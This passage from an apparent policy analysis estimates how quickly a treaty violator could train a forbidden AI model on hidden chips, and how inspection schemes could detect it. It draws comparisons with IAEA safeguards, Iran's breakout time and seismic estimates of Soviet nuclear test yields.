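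Combining detection methods can raise the rate. If satellites and informants each have a mean discovery time of 60 days and work independently, their combined mean is 30 days, and the chance of catching the slow cheater rises from 37% to 60%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same sites. According to Baker and colleagues, a cheater will choose the route the verifier watches least well, so the system is only about as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part.

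### Presenting the result

A government choosing an inspection schedule can plan around a low percentile of the window's length, but not the average, because the window will often be shorter than average. Given the planner's ranges, the window has a 95% chance of being longer than the 5th percentile.

| Percentile | Window, all four inputs uncertain | Window, requirement and chip count fixed |
|---|---|---|
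| 1st | none | 15.5 days |
| 5th | 3.1 days | 18.3 days |
| 10th | 6.0 days | 19.9 days |
| 25th | 13.2 days | 22.9 days |
| 50th | 27.1 days | 26.7 days |

The two cases have nearly the same median, so comparing only the medians would hide how much the lower percentiles differ. When the requirement and chip count are fixed, choosing the 5th percentile over the 25th shortens the window by less than five days. When all the inputs are uncertain, it shortens the window by three quarters, and the choice of percentile becomes as important as any technical input.

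Percentiles don't show what a short window would look like in practice, so the planner should add a few concrete scenarios. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above and adds another in the cheater's favor. The response takes 5 days and the mean discovery time is 60 days.

| Scenario | Run time | Window | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 chips, 40% utilization, 90% availability | 32.5 days | 27.5 days | 37% |
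| 55% utilization and 97% availability | 21.9 days | 16.9 days | 25% |
| 20,000 chips | 11.0 days | 6.0 days | 9% |
| 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 days | none | 0% |

Officials also need to know which uncertainty to work on. In *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), its guidance on risks from polluted sites, the US Environmental Protection Agency advises analysts to choose a method of sensitivity analysis that suits the decision. A *tornado chart* works well for this decision. Each input has a horizontal bar showing how far the result moves when that input goes from one end of its range to the other and the rest stay at their middle values. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

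*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the energy used by AI video generation, combines such a chart with three scenarios and 10,000 random draws. It uses the same random seed, the number that determines the draws, for all its results, so they are easier to compare and reproduce. For the example with four uncertain inputs, the table below shows where each bar would start and end, with its length in the last column. The response time has its own illustrative range.

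| Input | Range | Window | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP requirement | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 5 to 97 days | 91 days |
| Chips | 20,000 to 5,000 | 11 to 59 days | 48 days |
| Utilization | 55% to 30% | 19 to 38 days | 20 days |
| Response time | 14 to 2 days | 18 to 30 days | 12 days |
| Availability | 97% to 85% | 25 to 29 days | 4 days |

The response time ranks fourth, but it is the only input on the list that the verifier's side largely controls. Cutting it from 14 days to 2 would lengthen the window by 12 days regardless of the cheater's speed, and a run of less than two weeks would leave a window only with that cut.

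## What published verification studies have assumed

Few verification studies calculate a detection window. Most address narrower questions, such as how many chips inspectors should examine, how large a cluster can safely go unmonitored, how many chips a state could hide or how small a site satellites can find. The answers all depend on how fast chips train models, but only some studies give a speed.

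### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's inspectors look for saved traces of a forbidden run on a random sample of chips. The number they have to examine in each inspection period is

s = (Tm / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip gives the run away:

q = H / (aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

- H is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP, and *a* is the FLOP that one chip performs per day. The run therefore needs H/a chip-days.
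- T is the length of the run in days, so the run needs H/(aT) chips. Dividing by C, the number of chips the party owns, gives the share of its chips that took part.
- f is the average number of traces a chip saves per day, and Tm is the length of an inspection period in days. The chance that a participating chip saved at least one trace in that period is 1 − e^(−f × Tm).
- p is the probability of detection that the inspectors want. If they examine n chips, they miss the run with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the ratio of logarithms.
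- Tm/T spreads those n inspections evenly over the run.

The formula uses Shavit's conservative assumption of full utilization and assumes that training can be divided perfectly among any number of chips. One table entry considers a party with 100,000 H100s that carries out a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the run needs about 114,600 chip-days. Spread over a year, that is 314 chips, or 0.314% of the stock. Each chip saves a trace every ten days on average, so 95% of those 314 chips hold at least one after a 30-day period. The chance q that a randomly inspected chip holds a trace is therefore 0.298%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298) = 771 inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days.

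At 40% utilization, the same run would occupy 785 chips instead of 314. Each inspection would then be 2.5 times as likely to hit one of them, and 308 inspections a year would be enough.

The number of chips inspectors have to examine is roughly proportional to the number of forbidden runs the whole stock could complete. At full utilization, a stock of 100,000 H100s could complete 319 such runs a year, and inspectors have to examine about 2.4 chips per run. At 40% utilization, the same stock could complete only 127 runs.

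The next table shows what happens if inspectors plan for 40% and are wrong.

| Cheater's actual utilization | Chips in the run | Inspections a year for a 90% chance | Chance of detection with 308 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 314 | 771 | 60% |
| 80% (physical ceiling) | 392 | 617 | 68% |
| 56% (best demonstrated) | 561 | 432 | 81% |
| 40% | 785 | 308 | 90% |
| 25% (typical recent run) | 1,256 | 192 | 98% |

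Planning for 40% utilization saves 463 inspections a year but lowers the chance of detecting a very skilled team to about 80%. The same assumption does much more harm when sizing the detection window, where a fast enough cheater leaves the verifier no time at all. The cheater's training speed has little effect on the number of inspections needed. A run squeezed into 30 days needs about 3,800 chips but passes through only one inspection period, so the formula gives 758 inspections a year instead of 771.

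Great powers that signed a treaty could presumably afford the extra inspections too. Shavit estimates that catching a run of this size anywhere among 10 million future chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Assuming 40% utilization would reduce the number to 93, a difference of 139 inspectors.

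Training could in principle run faster than full utilization implies, because full utilization refers to the 16-bit peak and the 8-bit peak is twice as high. A cheater who reached the 8-bit peak would train at 160% of the speed Shavit assumes, and 771 inspections would then catch the run 76% of the time. No publicly reported run has come close to that speed, but calculating a true upper bound requires choosing a number format first.

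The scheme is less cautious about other inputs. Traces from the first H FLOP of a run don't prove a violation, because the party could have stopped at the limit. Shavit therefore promises a 90% chance of detection only for runs of at least 2H, which is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in this example. Unless inspectors halve H, which doubles the number of inspections, this factor of two favors the cheater and cancels most of the 2.5-fold margin gained by assuming full utilization instead of 40%.

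The formula also depends on C, the number of chips the party owns, and inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. Shavit acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate, and that these chips limit how small a run the system can reliably detect. Even with a cautious throughput assumption, the 90% figure applies only to known chips.

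Shavit shows uncertainty by repeating the calculation for six run sizes and three chip stock sizes. The results range from 7 to 2.4 million inspections a year, but all assume full utilization.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* defines a serious violation by the number of chips involved, which avoids the question of speed. Its figures are consistent with the same sampling arithmetic. But setting the threshold at 10,000 chips still requires some idea of how much training that many chips can do.

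### How many chips to leave unmonitored

Scher and colleagues needed a training speed in their draft treaty to show that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s is too slow to be dangerous.

On an H100, their assumption of 50% utilization in 8-bit format gives the same speed as Shavit's assumption of full utilization in 16-bit format, about 10^15 FLOP per second, so it is no less cautious.

The table compares that speed with 40% of the 16-bit peak. It includes the draft's separate limit on further training of existing models, which Scher and colleagues leave out when they justify the 16-chip figure.

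| Limit in the draft | 16 H100s at full 16-bit peak | 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, monitoring required | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, ban on further training of older models | 73 days | 183 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, ban on training | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |

The slower column is closer to what H100s have achieved, even with 8-bit arithmetic. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 tests, H100s ran at 37% of their 16-bit peak. At that rate, 16 H100s would take 5.4 years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

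Scher and colleagues conclude that reaching the banned level on an unmonitored cluster would be "somewhat impractical". Even a training time of two years supports that conclusion. If training methods improve threefold a year and the cheater can't get new chips, no run longer than about 11 months is worth attempting, and 16 H100s would do less than half of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The middle row supports the conclusion less well, because 73 days is a practical length for a training run and even 183 days might be feasible.

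Assuming a fast cheater makes the chip limit stricter. If the drafters had accepted two years as slow enough but assumed 40% utilization, they could have allowed 40 chips instead of 16. That would have made the treaty easier to enforce, since they say in their notes that small clusters are much harder to find. They are unsure whether sites with 1,000 chips could be found and think that anything below 100 may be quite difficult. But they note that the limit might have to fall to 8 chips, which would double every duration in the table.

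Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability. At that rate, continued research would make up the 2.5-fold difference between the columns in ten months. Such progress is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as training.

The draft gives a single value for each of these times. Its cost estimates for existing models also assume 50% utilization. At 20%, which is closer to what large runs achieve in 8-bit format, those estimates would be 2.5 times as high. A high utilization figure is cautious for estimating what a determined cheater could do, but it underestimates what an ordinary developer would pay.

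The draft also gives parties 120 days after the treaty takes effect to gather their chips into declared sites, which is long enough for a large training run. At the training speed used in the draft, 10,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in that time, 100 times the limit. At 40% utilization and 90% availability, they could do 3.7 × 10^25, still 37 times the limit. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative in which clusters of more than 100,000 H100s come under monitoring within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30. That would leave less time for a last large run, though they warn that staging might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

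Scher and colleagues also concede that allowing any AI chips to exist may give a country that abandons the treaty time to finish before others can stop it. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the parties instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. With a delay that long, an error of a factor of two or three in utilization would hardly matter.

### How many chips a cheater could have

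Two studies from 2026 give ranges for the chip count. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its 80% interval for secretly diverted chips is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. This assumes a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal and leaves the United States without unambiguous evidence, and an American side that is also competent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a related estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% missing, close to the top of the interval.

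The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the percentage interval would correspond to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. In the branch that follows a secret project, the project has about 500,000.

Epoch AI's 90% range for chips already smuggled into China, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false or overstated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and authorities have noticed between 10% and 80% of the total. This gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6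 million. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, which gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The separate estimates have ranges of about 9-fold and 10-fold, but the combined range is only 5.5-fold because a high draw from one is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower range is reasonable if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. However, some of the same smuggled chips probably appear in both, and both depend heavily on investigative journalism, so the true uncertainty may be wider. The median is in line with a ChinaTalk estimate that Epoch AI uses for comparison, which is 452,000 (range 194,000 to 1.3 million).

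The two intervals use different confidence levels, which makes *AI 2040*'s look narrower than it is. If the underlying distribution were lognormal, its 14-fold range at 80% confidence would become about 30-fold at 90%. It makes sense that a forecast of a secret program is much less certain than an estimate of past smuggling.

Both studies estimate the number of chips, so a verifier needs a utilization figure to calculate how long a run would take on them. The next table gives run times for 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the proposed agreements, assuming that all the chips are used for a single run.

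| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Estimate | Full utilization, no failures | 40% utilization, 90% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | *AI 2040*, low end | 59 days | 163 days |
| 2.8 million | *AI 2040*, high end | 4.2 days | 12 days |
| 290,000 | Epoch AI, low end | 40 days | 112 days |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI, median | 18 days | 49 days |
| 1.6 million | Epoch AI, high end | 7.3 days | 20 days |

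Within each interval, the chip count matters more than the 2.8-fold difference between the two columns. But the short run times in the table exaggerate the danger, at least for smuggled chips. Smuggled chips went to many buyers, and one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so they aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which could declare them if it joined a treaty. However, Epoch AI leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet.

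The H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit peak. Scher and colleagues define the unit by either the 16-bit peak or a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The choice can matter for newer chips. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s by its 16-bit speed but as 3.8 by the score for its 4-bit speed, so six of them would be under the draft's limit of 16 by the first measure and over it by the second.

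Peak speeds only roughly predict how different chips compare in training. A GB200's peak speed is 2.5 times an H100's at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, but it trained 2.8 times as fast in NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 tests. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of chips.

### How small a site inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten ask what size of hidden data center the known detection methods would miss. They rate each method at four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, with and without active concealment. Without concealment, they think inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

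The verifier has a tenfold range for the size of the largest cluster that might escape notice. On such a cluster, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 3.3 to 32.5 days at 40% utilization and 90% availability, or 1.2 to 11.7 days at full utilization without failures.

The lower figure of 10,000 comes from a single open study of software trained to recognize data centers in satellite images, which Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge is thin evidence. The software found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study can't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. The real limit could be as low as a few thousand H100s, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. A cheater limited to 3,200 H100s would need 102 days for 10^25 FLOP at the slower speed, three times as long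 as with 10,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten say a method stops working at some FLOP limit "or equivalent metric", but they report their results in numbers of chips. Converting chips to FLOP requires both a utilization figure and a length of time. If the longest run that could escape notice were 30 days, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at full utilization and 9.2 × 10^24 at the slower speed. A limit of 10^25 FLOP falls between the two. So whether satellites that find every site above 10,000 chips can enforce that limit depends on a throughput assumption, which they don't make.

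### Schemes that count chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart propose checking declared sites for unexplained chip-hours, which works only if inspectors know how many chip-hours a forbidden run takes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither this proposal nor the one by Baker and colleagues specifies how large a forbidden run is, because both are about verification methods and leave the limit to the agreement.

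Converting an agreement's compute limit into chip-hours requires an assumption about utilization. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours at full 16-bit utilization and 702,000 at 40%. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. To rule out a forbidden run in that month, inspectors have to account for all but 3.9% of those hours if they assume full utilization, or all but 9.8% if they assume 40%.

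In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies slow down by using less of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable. Each company would log its work in chip-hours and publish the share that goes to such research, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. They argue that ordinary record-keeping would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

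If inspectors achieved the same accuracy at the 10,000-chip site, they could miss 432,000 chip-hours a month. At full utilization, that is enough for 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit of 10^24, so the site would fail. At 40% utilization, it is enough for only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the site would pass.

Chip-hours also don't measure changes in efficiency. In Dean and Larsen's example, the chip-hours spent on capability research fall by a factor of 3.3. If the company also raised utilization in its remaining research from 25% to 56%, the work done would fall by a factor of only 1.5. Such an improvement would be unusually large, but a company with less computing power for research would have strong reason to use it more efficiently, even if it did not intend to cheat.

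### The assumptions side by side

| Study | What it estimates | Training speed | Which side the assumption favors | How it shows uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Chips to inspect | 100% of 16-bit peak | Fast cheater | Several run sizes and chip stocks |
| Scher and colleagues | Safe size for unmonitored clusters | 50% of 8-bit peak, the same speed on an H100 | Fast cheater | Single values |
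| *AI 2040* | Chips diverted before a deal | Not part of the chip estimate | Competent effort on both sides | 80% interval |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China | None, counts chips by 8-bit peak | Neither, a central estimate | 90% interval |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Smallest site that inspectors can find | None, counts chips | Separate ratings with and without concealment | Ratings at four sizes |
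| Dean and Larsen | Share of chip-hours used for capability research | Counts hours, not FLOP | Allows for attempts to cheat | Error of about 6% |

The studies that state a training speed give no range for it, and the most careful ranges are for chip counts. No study in the table uses a range of chip counts to calculate a range of days. A planner who wants a range in days has to combine numbers from several studies and check that the units match.

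Rahman's model of distributed training, published in May 2026, is more explicit about its assumptions than most. Rahman identifies which ones favor the evader and provides optimistic, expected and conservative settings.

Published studies also largely leave out hardware failures. Neither Shavit nor Scher and colleagues deduct time for them, which again makes a cheater look faster. For an experienced team with availability above 90%, this omission changes the run time by less than a tenth as much as the utilization assumption does. If availability is 65%, it makes the run look a third shorter than it would be.

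Omitting response time is more serious, because a slow response can eliminate the window. Koopmanschap and Barten state that their analysis ends at detection, and Shavit's main examples are about finding runs that have already finished. If a verifier found a 100,000-chip site on the first day of a 10^25 FLOP run but took five days to respond, it would be too late to interrupt training, because the run would take less than four days even at the slower speed.

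## How nuclear verification chose between worst-case and typical figures

Nuclear inspectors had to choose between worst-case and typical figures long before anyone proposed limits on AI training. They too have to estimate how quickly a state could finish something forbidden without being able to watch the secret part of the work. International inspectors assumed that a cheating state would be very well prepared. Analysts of Iran's nuclear program mostly used the output its machines had already achieved. In a dispute over Soviet bomb tests, the US government kept to a figure that made the Soviet Union look guilty.

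### Inspecting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material with which the Agency can't rule out a state making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It corresponds to the FLOP requirement. *Conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb, and it corresponds to the run time. *Timeliness goals* are the Agency's target times for detecting a diversion and determine how often inspectors visit.

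The table gives the values in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001). The quantities and conversion times are the same in the 2022 edition. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% U-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg U-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
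| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg U-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in fuel from a reactor | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg U-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are close to a best case for the cheater. They assume that it has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes with dummy parts, and finished the rest of the bomb. The IAEA bases its standard inspection criteria on the premise that it can't rule out such capabilities in any state, whatever else it knows about that state. The matching assumption for AI would be that the cheater has a hidden cluster and that its team has already found the faults and rehearsed the run.

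History suggests that the shortest of these times is realistic. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

The inspection schedule is looser. A cheater who diverted metal the day after a monthly visit could finish the parts in 10 days, almost three weeks before inspectors returned. Even if the diversion happened on a random day, inspectors would have only about a one in three chance of visiting within those 10 days. Cochran calls the gap between the conversion time and the goal puzzling, and notes that limited resources and resistance from member countries keep actual inspections below even the goals. Both periods also leave out the response time. Cochran considers them too short for the Agency to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomacy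 to stop the bomb.

The quantities drew stronger criticism. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, called for an eightfold cut, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of U-235. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded 20 kilotons (equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT). Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with 3 kg would still have yielded about 1 kiloton. In 1951 American designers got about the same yield from 1 to 2 kg.

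Cochran and Paine's example of a fuel plant shows why the threshold matters. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the plant's equipment, and the operator can measure it only to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kg, close to the Agency's threshold. With a threshold of 1 kg, inspectors would have to order a clean-out within the first year. Waiting the full five years could let the operator hide the removal of another 6 kg, which Cochran and Paine estimate is enough for six small bombs.

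The Agency's head of safeguards replied in a letter, which Cochran and Paine reprint, that repeated reviews had covered the mass of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had found too little reason to change the values. Inspectors also have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount, even one below the threshold. A spokesman, however, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. He said that member states set the estimates and that lowering them could easily double the Agency's $68 million annual inspection bill.

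Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, objected that skilled designers could build a bomb with less plutonium but terrorists might not be able to. This objection is a weaker defense of the IAEA's figure because the agency's inspections mainly guard against governments, which can hire skilled designers.

The IAEA's significant quantity values have not changed. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, according to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which makes the number a political issue in an underfunded agency.

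The International Atomic Energy Agency assumed that a cheater would work fast, but it used a high estimate of the material the cheater would need. An AI verifier would do something similar if it assumed full utilization but set the FLOP requirement several times too high. The high material estimate saved money, but critics say it also meant that a state could remove enough material for several bombs within the measurement error.

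### Iran's breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas to raise its share of U-235, and analysts measure the effort in *separative work units* (SWU). The calculation has the same form as the run-time formula:

breakout time = SWU needed for one weapon / (centrifuges × yearly SWU per centrifuge)

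Published estimates of Iran's breakout time varied widely. Jones, in *Greg Jones Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations*, calculated that Iran could obtain enough uranium in as little as 2 months. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, put the minimum at 6 months. The International Institute for Strategic Studies had estimated 2 years or more. Analysts had no actual breakout to check these estimates against.

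Analysts estimating Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, had a record of production to work from. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, reported that Iran's standard IR-1 centrifuges had each averaged 0.75 to 1 separative work units (SWU) a year. If each machine produces 0.75 SWU instead of 1, breakout takes a third longer.

Even deliberately alarming estimates used realistic figures for centrifuge output. The AEI Critical Threats Project's "worst-case" scenario (2012) was pessimistic about Iran's decisions, assuming that it would devote all 6,208 operating centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, to weapons and start between inspections. But the scenario assumed an output of 0.9 SWU a year per machine, roughly what Iran had demonstrated.

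Analysts also had to correct for losses between centrifuges, which work in linked groups called cascades. Textbook formulas assume an ideal cascade, so they are the counterpart of a chip's peak throughput. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* describes a calculator that adjusts for these losses, because the ideal formulas consistently underestimated Iran's breakout times.

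The opposite mistake is to deduct losses twice. The Institute for Science and International Security accused another study of using a low output per centrifuge, which already reflected inefficiency, and then raising the work needed for one weapon from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU. The second step lengthened the estimated breakout time by two thirds. Counting a cluster's downtime twice would be the same error.

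The uranium Iran started with mattered far more than either correction. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes a description of low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work". In an example from the Washington Institute, a cheater starting with partly enriched uranium needs only 17.7 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade product, or about 490 SWU for a significant quantity. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that enriching five weapons' worth of uranium from 60% U-235 takes 480 SWU, or 96 SWU per weapon.

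The next table applies these amounts to 5,000 IR-1s, on the assumption that Iran has enough of the starting material and can rearrange its cascades instantly. The amount of uranium per weapon differs slightly between rows.

| Starting material | SWU for one weapon | Time at 1 SWU per centrifuge | Time at 0.75 SWU per centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,000 | 14 months | 19 months |
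| Partly enriched uranium | 490 | 36 days | 48 days |
| Uranium at 60% | 96 | 7 days | 9 days |

The starting material changes the time by a factor of about 60, and centrifuge output changes it by a factor of 1.3. Similarly, an AI cheater can save more time by starting from a capable existing model than by greatly increasing utilization.

### Setting the one-year target

In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, American officials first chose a breakout time of one year, up from an estimated two or three months, and then looked for limits on Iran's equipment that would produce it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, one way was to keep Iran's low-enriched uranium below the roughly 1,000 kg needed for a significant quantity, so that Iran would also have to enrich some natural uranium. One calculation gave a breakout time of a year for 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 500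 kg of low-enriched uranium. The final agreement allowed 5,060 operating IR-1s, as the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* explains, and 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%.

The year depended on the assumed output per centrifuge. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defends a figure of 1 SWU per centrifuge on the grounds that Iran wanted a large stock of enriched uranium as quickly as possible, so it had little reason to hold its machines back and make them look slow. This is a good argument for trusting a realized figure, but it holds only if the suspect wanted high output when the output was measured. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's warning that the IAEA couldn't verify the capacity an enrichment plant's operator declared, so the operator could understate it and produce extra uranium after inspectors left.

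Strategic Simplicity's blog post *Coming Up Short* reconstructs the year month by month. Iran starts with 5,000 SWU of yearly capacity and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and adds about 340 centrifuges a month. It has enough low-enriched uranium for a weapon after seven months and could enrich that to weapons grade in just under two more. The remaining three months are a rough allowance for rearranging the cascades, which depends on a judgment about how fast Iranian engineers could work.

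The estimates also changed when analysts learned more about future capacity. The agreement would let Iran install better centrifuges in later years. After seeing the confidential plan for them, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) cut its estimate for the thirteenth year from six months to four.

Iran's stockpile later shortened the time much further. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, in the version from around 2020, concluded that Iran couldn't make a sudden dash to an arsenal of five warheads in any practical length of time. A later version from Iran Watch, written when Iran had uranium enriched to 60%, estimated that enriching enough for five to eight weapons would take up to two weeks. It called this a theoretical minimum, but still based it on the past performance of the IR-1 centrifuges and rated the newer machines below their nominal output.

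A more cautious assumption would have made the agreement harder to reach. If negotiators had credited each IR-1 with 2 SWU, they could have allowed only about half as many centrifuges for the same breakout time, and Iran might have refused. A more relaxed assumption risked leaving too little time to respond. If negotiators had set the limits for 0.75 SWU per machine and Iran had achieved 1, breakout would have taken nine months instead of the promised year. A government that planned around the two-year estimate when the two-month one was right would have had no time to respond.

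### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to observe it, although neither had ratified it. American analysts estimated the explosive yield of Soviet tests from the strength, or *magnitude*, of seismic waves recorded at distant stations.

The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada but had little such data from the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, explains why the Nevada figures didn't apply to Soviet tests. Hot, partly molten rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves that pass through the Earth's interior. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits them well, so the same bomb looked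 much larger if it exploded there.

Analysts correct for this by subtracting a number from the Soviet magnitude. With the formula for large tests in Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the conversion becomes

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − correction) − 4.95

Magnitudes are logarithmic, so a small change in the correction has a large effect on the estimated yield. The table shows the estimates for a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.2, about the highest recorded in the years after the limit took effect.

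| Correction | Basis | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treats the Soviet site like Nevada | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government, from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | Best fit for the Soviet Arctic site | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Best fit for the Kazakh site | 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh write that the government chose a correction of 0.2 without giving reasons, when evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for the Kazakh site. Evernden wasn't neutral, since he had helped discover the effect in the early 1970s, but different methods supported the higher figure. Yields calculated from waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which largely bypass the hot rock, implied a correction of about 0.45. Wave arrival times at a station near the site gave the same value.

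The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that the Soviets had broken the treaty. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists disagreed. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have central yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods made about as many American tests appear to exceed the limit. Statistical studies, including one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

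Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest recent tests. They thought the tests might have slightly exceeded the limit, the correction might need to be higher still, or the local rock might have affected the signal. The two governments had agreed in advance that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year wouldn't count as violations.

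### Random and systematic error

Officials also misinterpreted the remaining uncertainty. The Defense Department told senators that seismic estimates were accurate to a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less was under 1 in 40. The chance of two such tests both measuring that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was 1 in 64,000. A cheater can't control random error, which is as likely to make a test look larger as smaller.

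Systematic error is different because it shifts every yield estimate in the same direction. If analysts had used a correction of 0.45 where 0.35 was right, they would have underestimated every yield by a quarter, and a 200-kiloton test would have looked legal. If the Soviet government had known this, it could have exploited the error repeatedly.

A wrong utilization figure is an error of this second kind, and the cheater knows the true figure. If a verifier assumes 40% and a skilled team reaches 56%, the team finishes the 32.5-day run in about 23 days, and it can count on the same advantage in every later run.

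American officials also raised the accuracy they demanded. In 1974 they accepted a factor of two. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, a system that uses a cable buried near the bomb to measure the shock wave. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that many people suspected officials had chosen the standard to fit the system they preferred.

Direct measurement helped end the dispute. Scientists from both countries measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the treaty's ratification that December, 16 years after its signing, to the success of those experiments.

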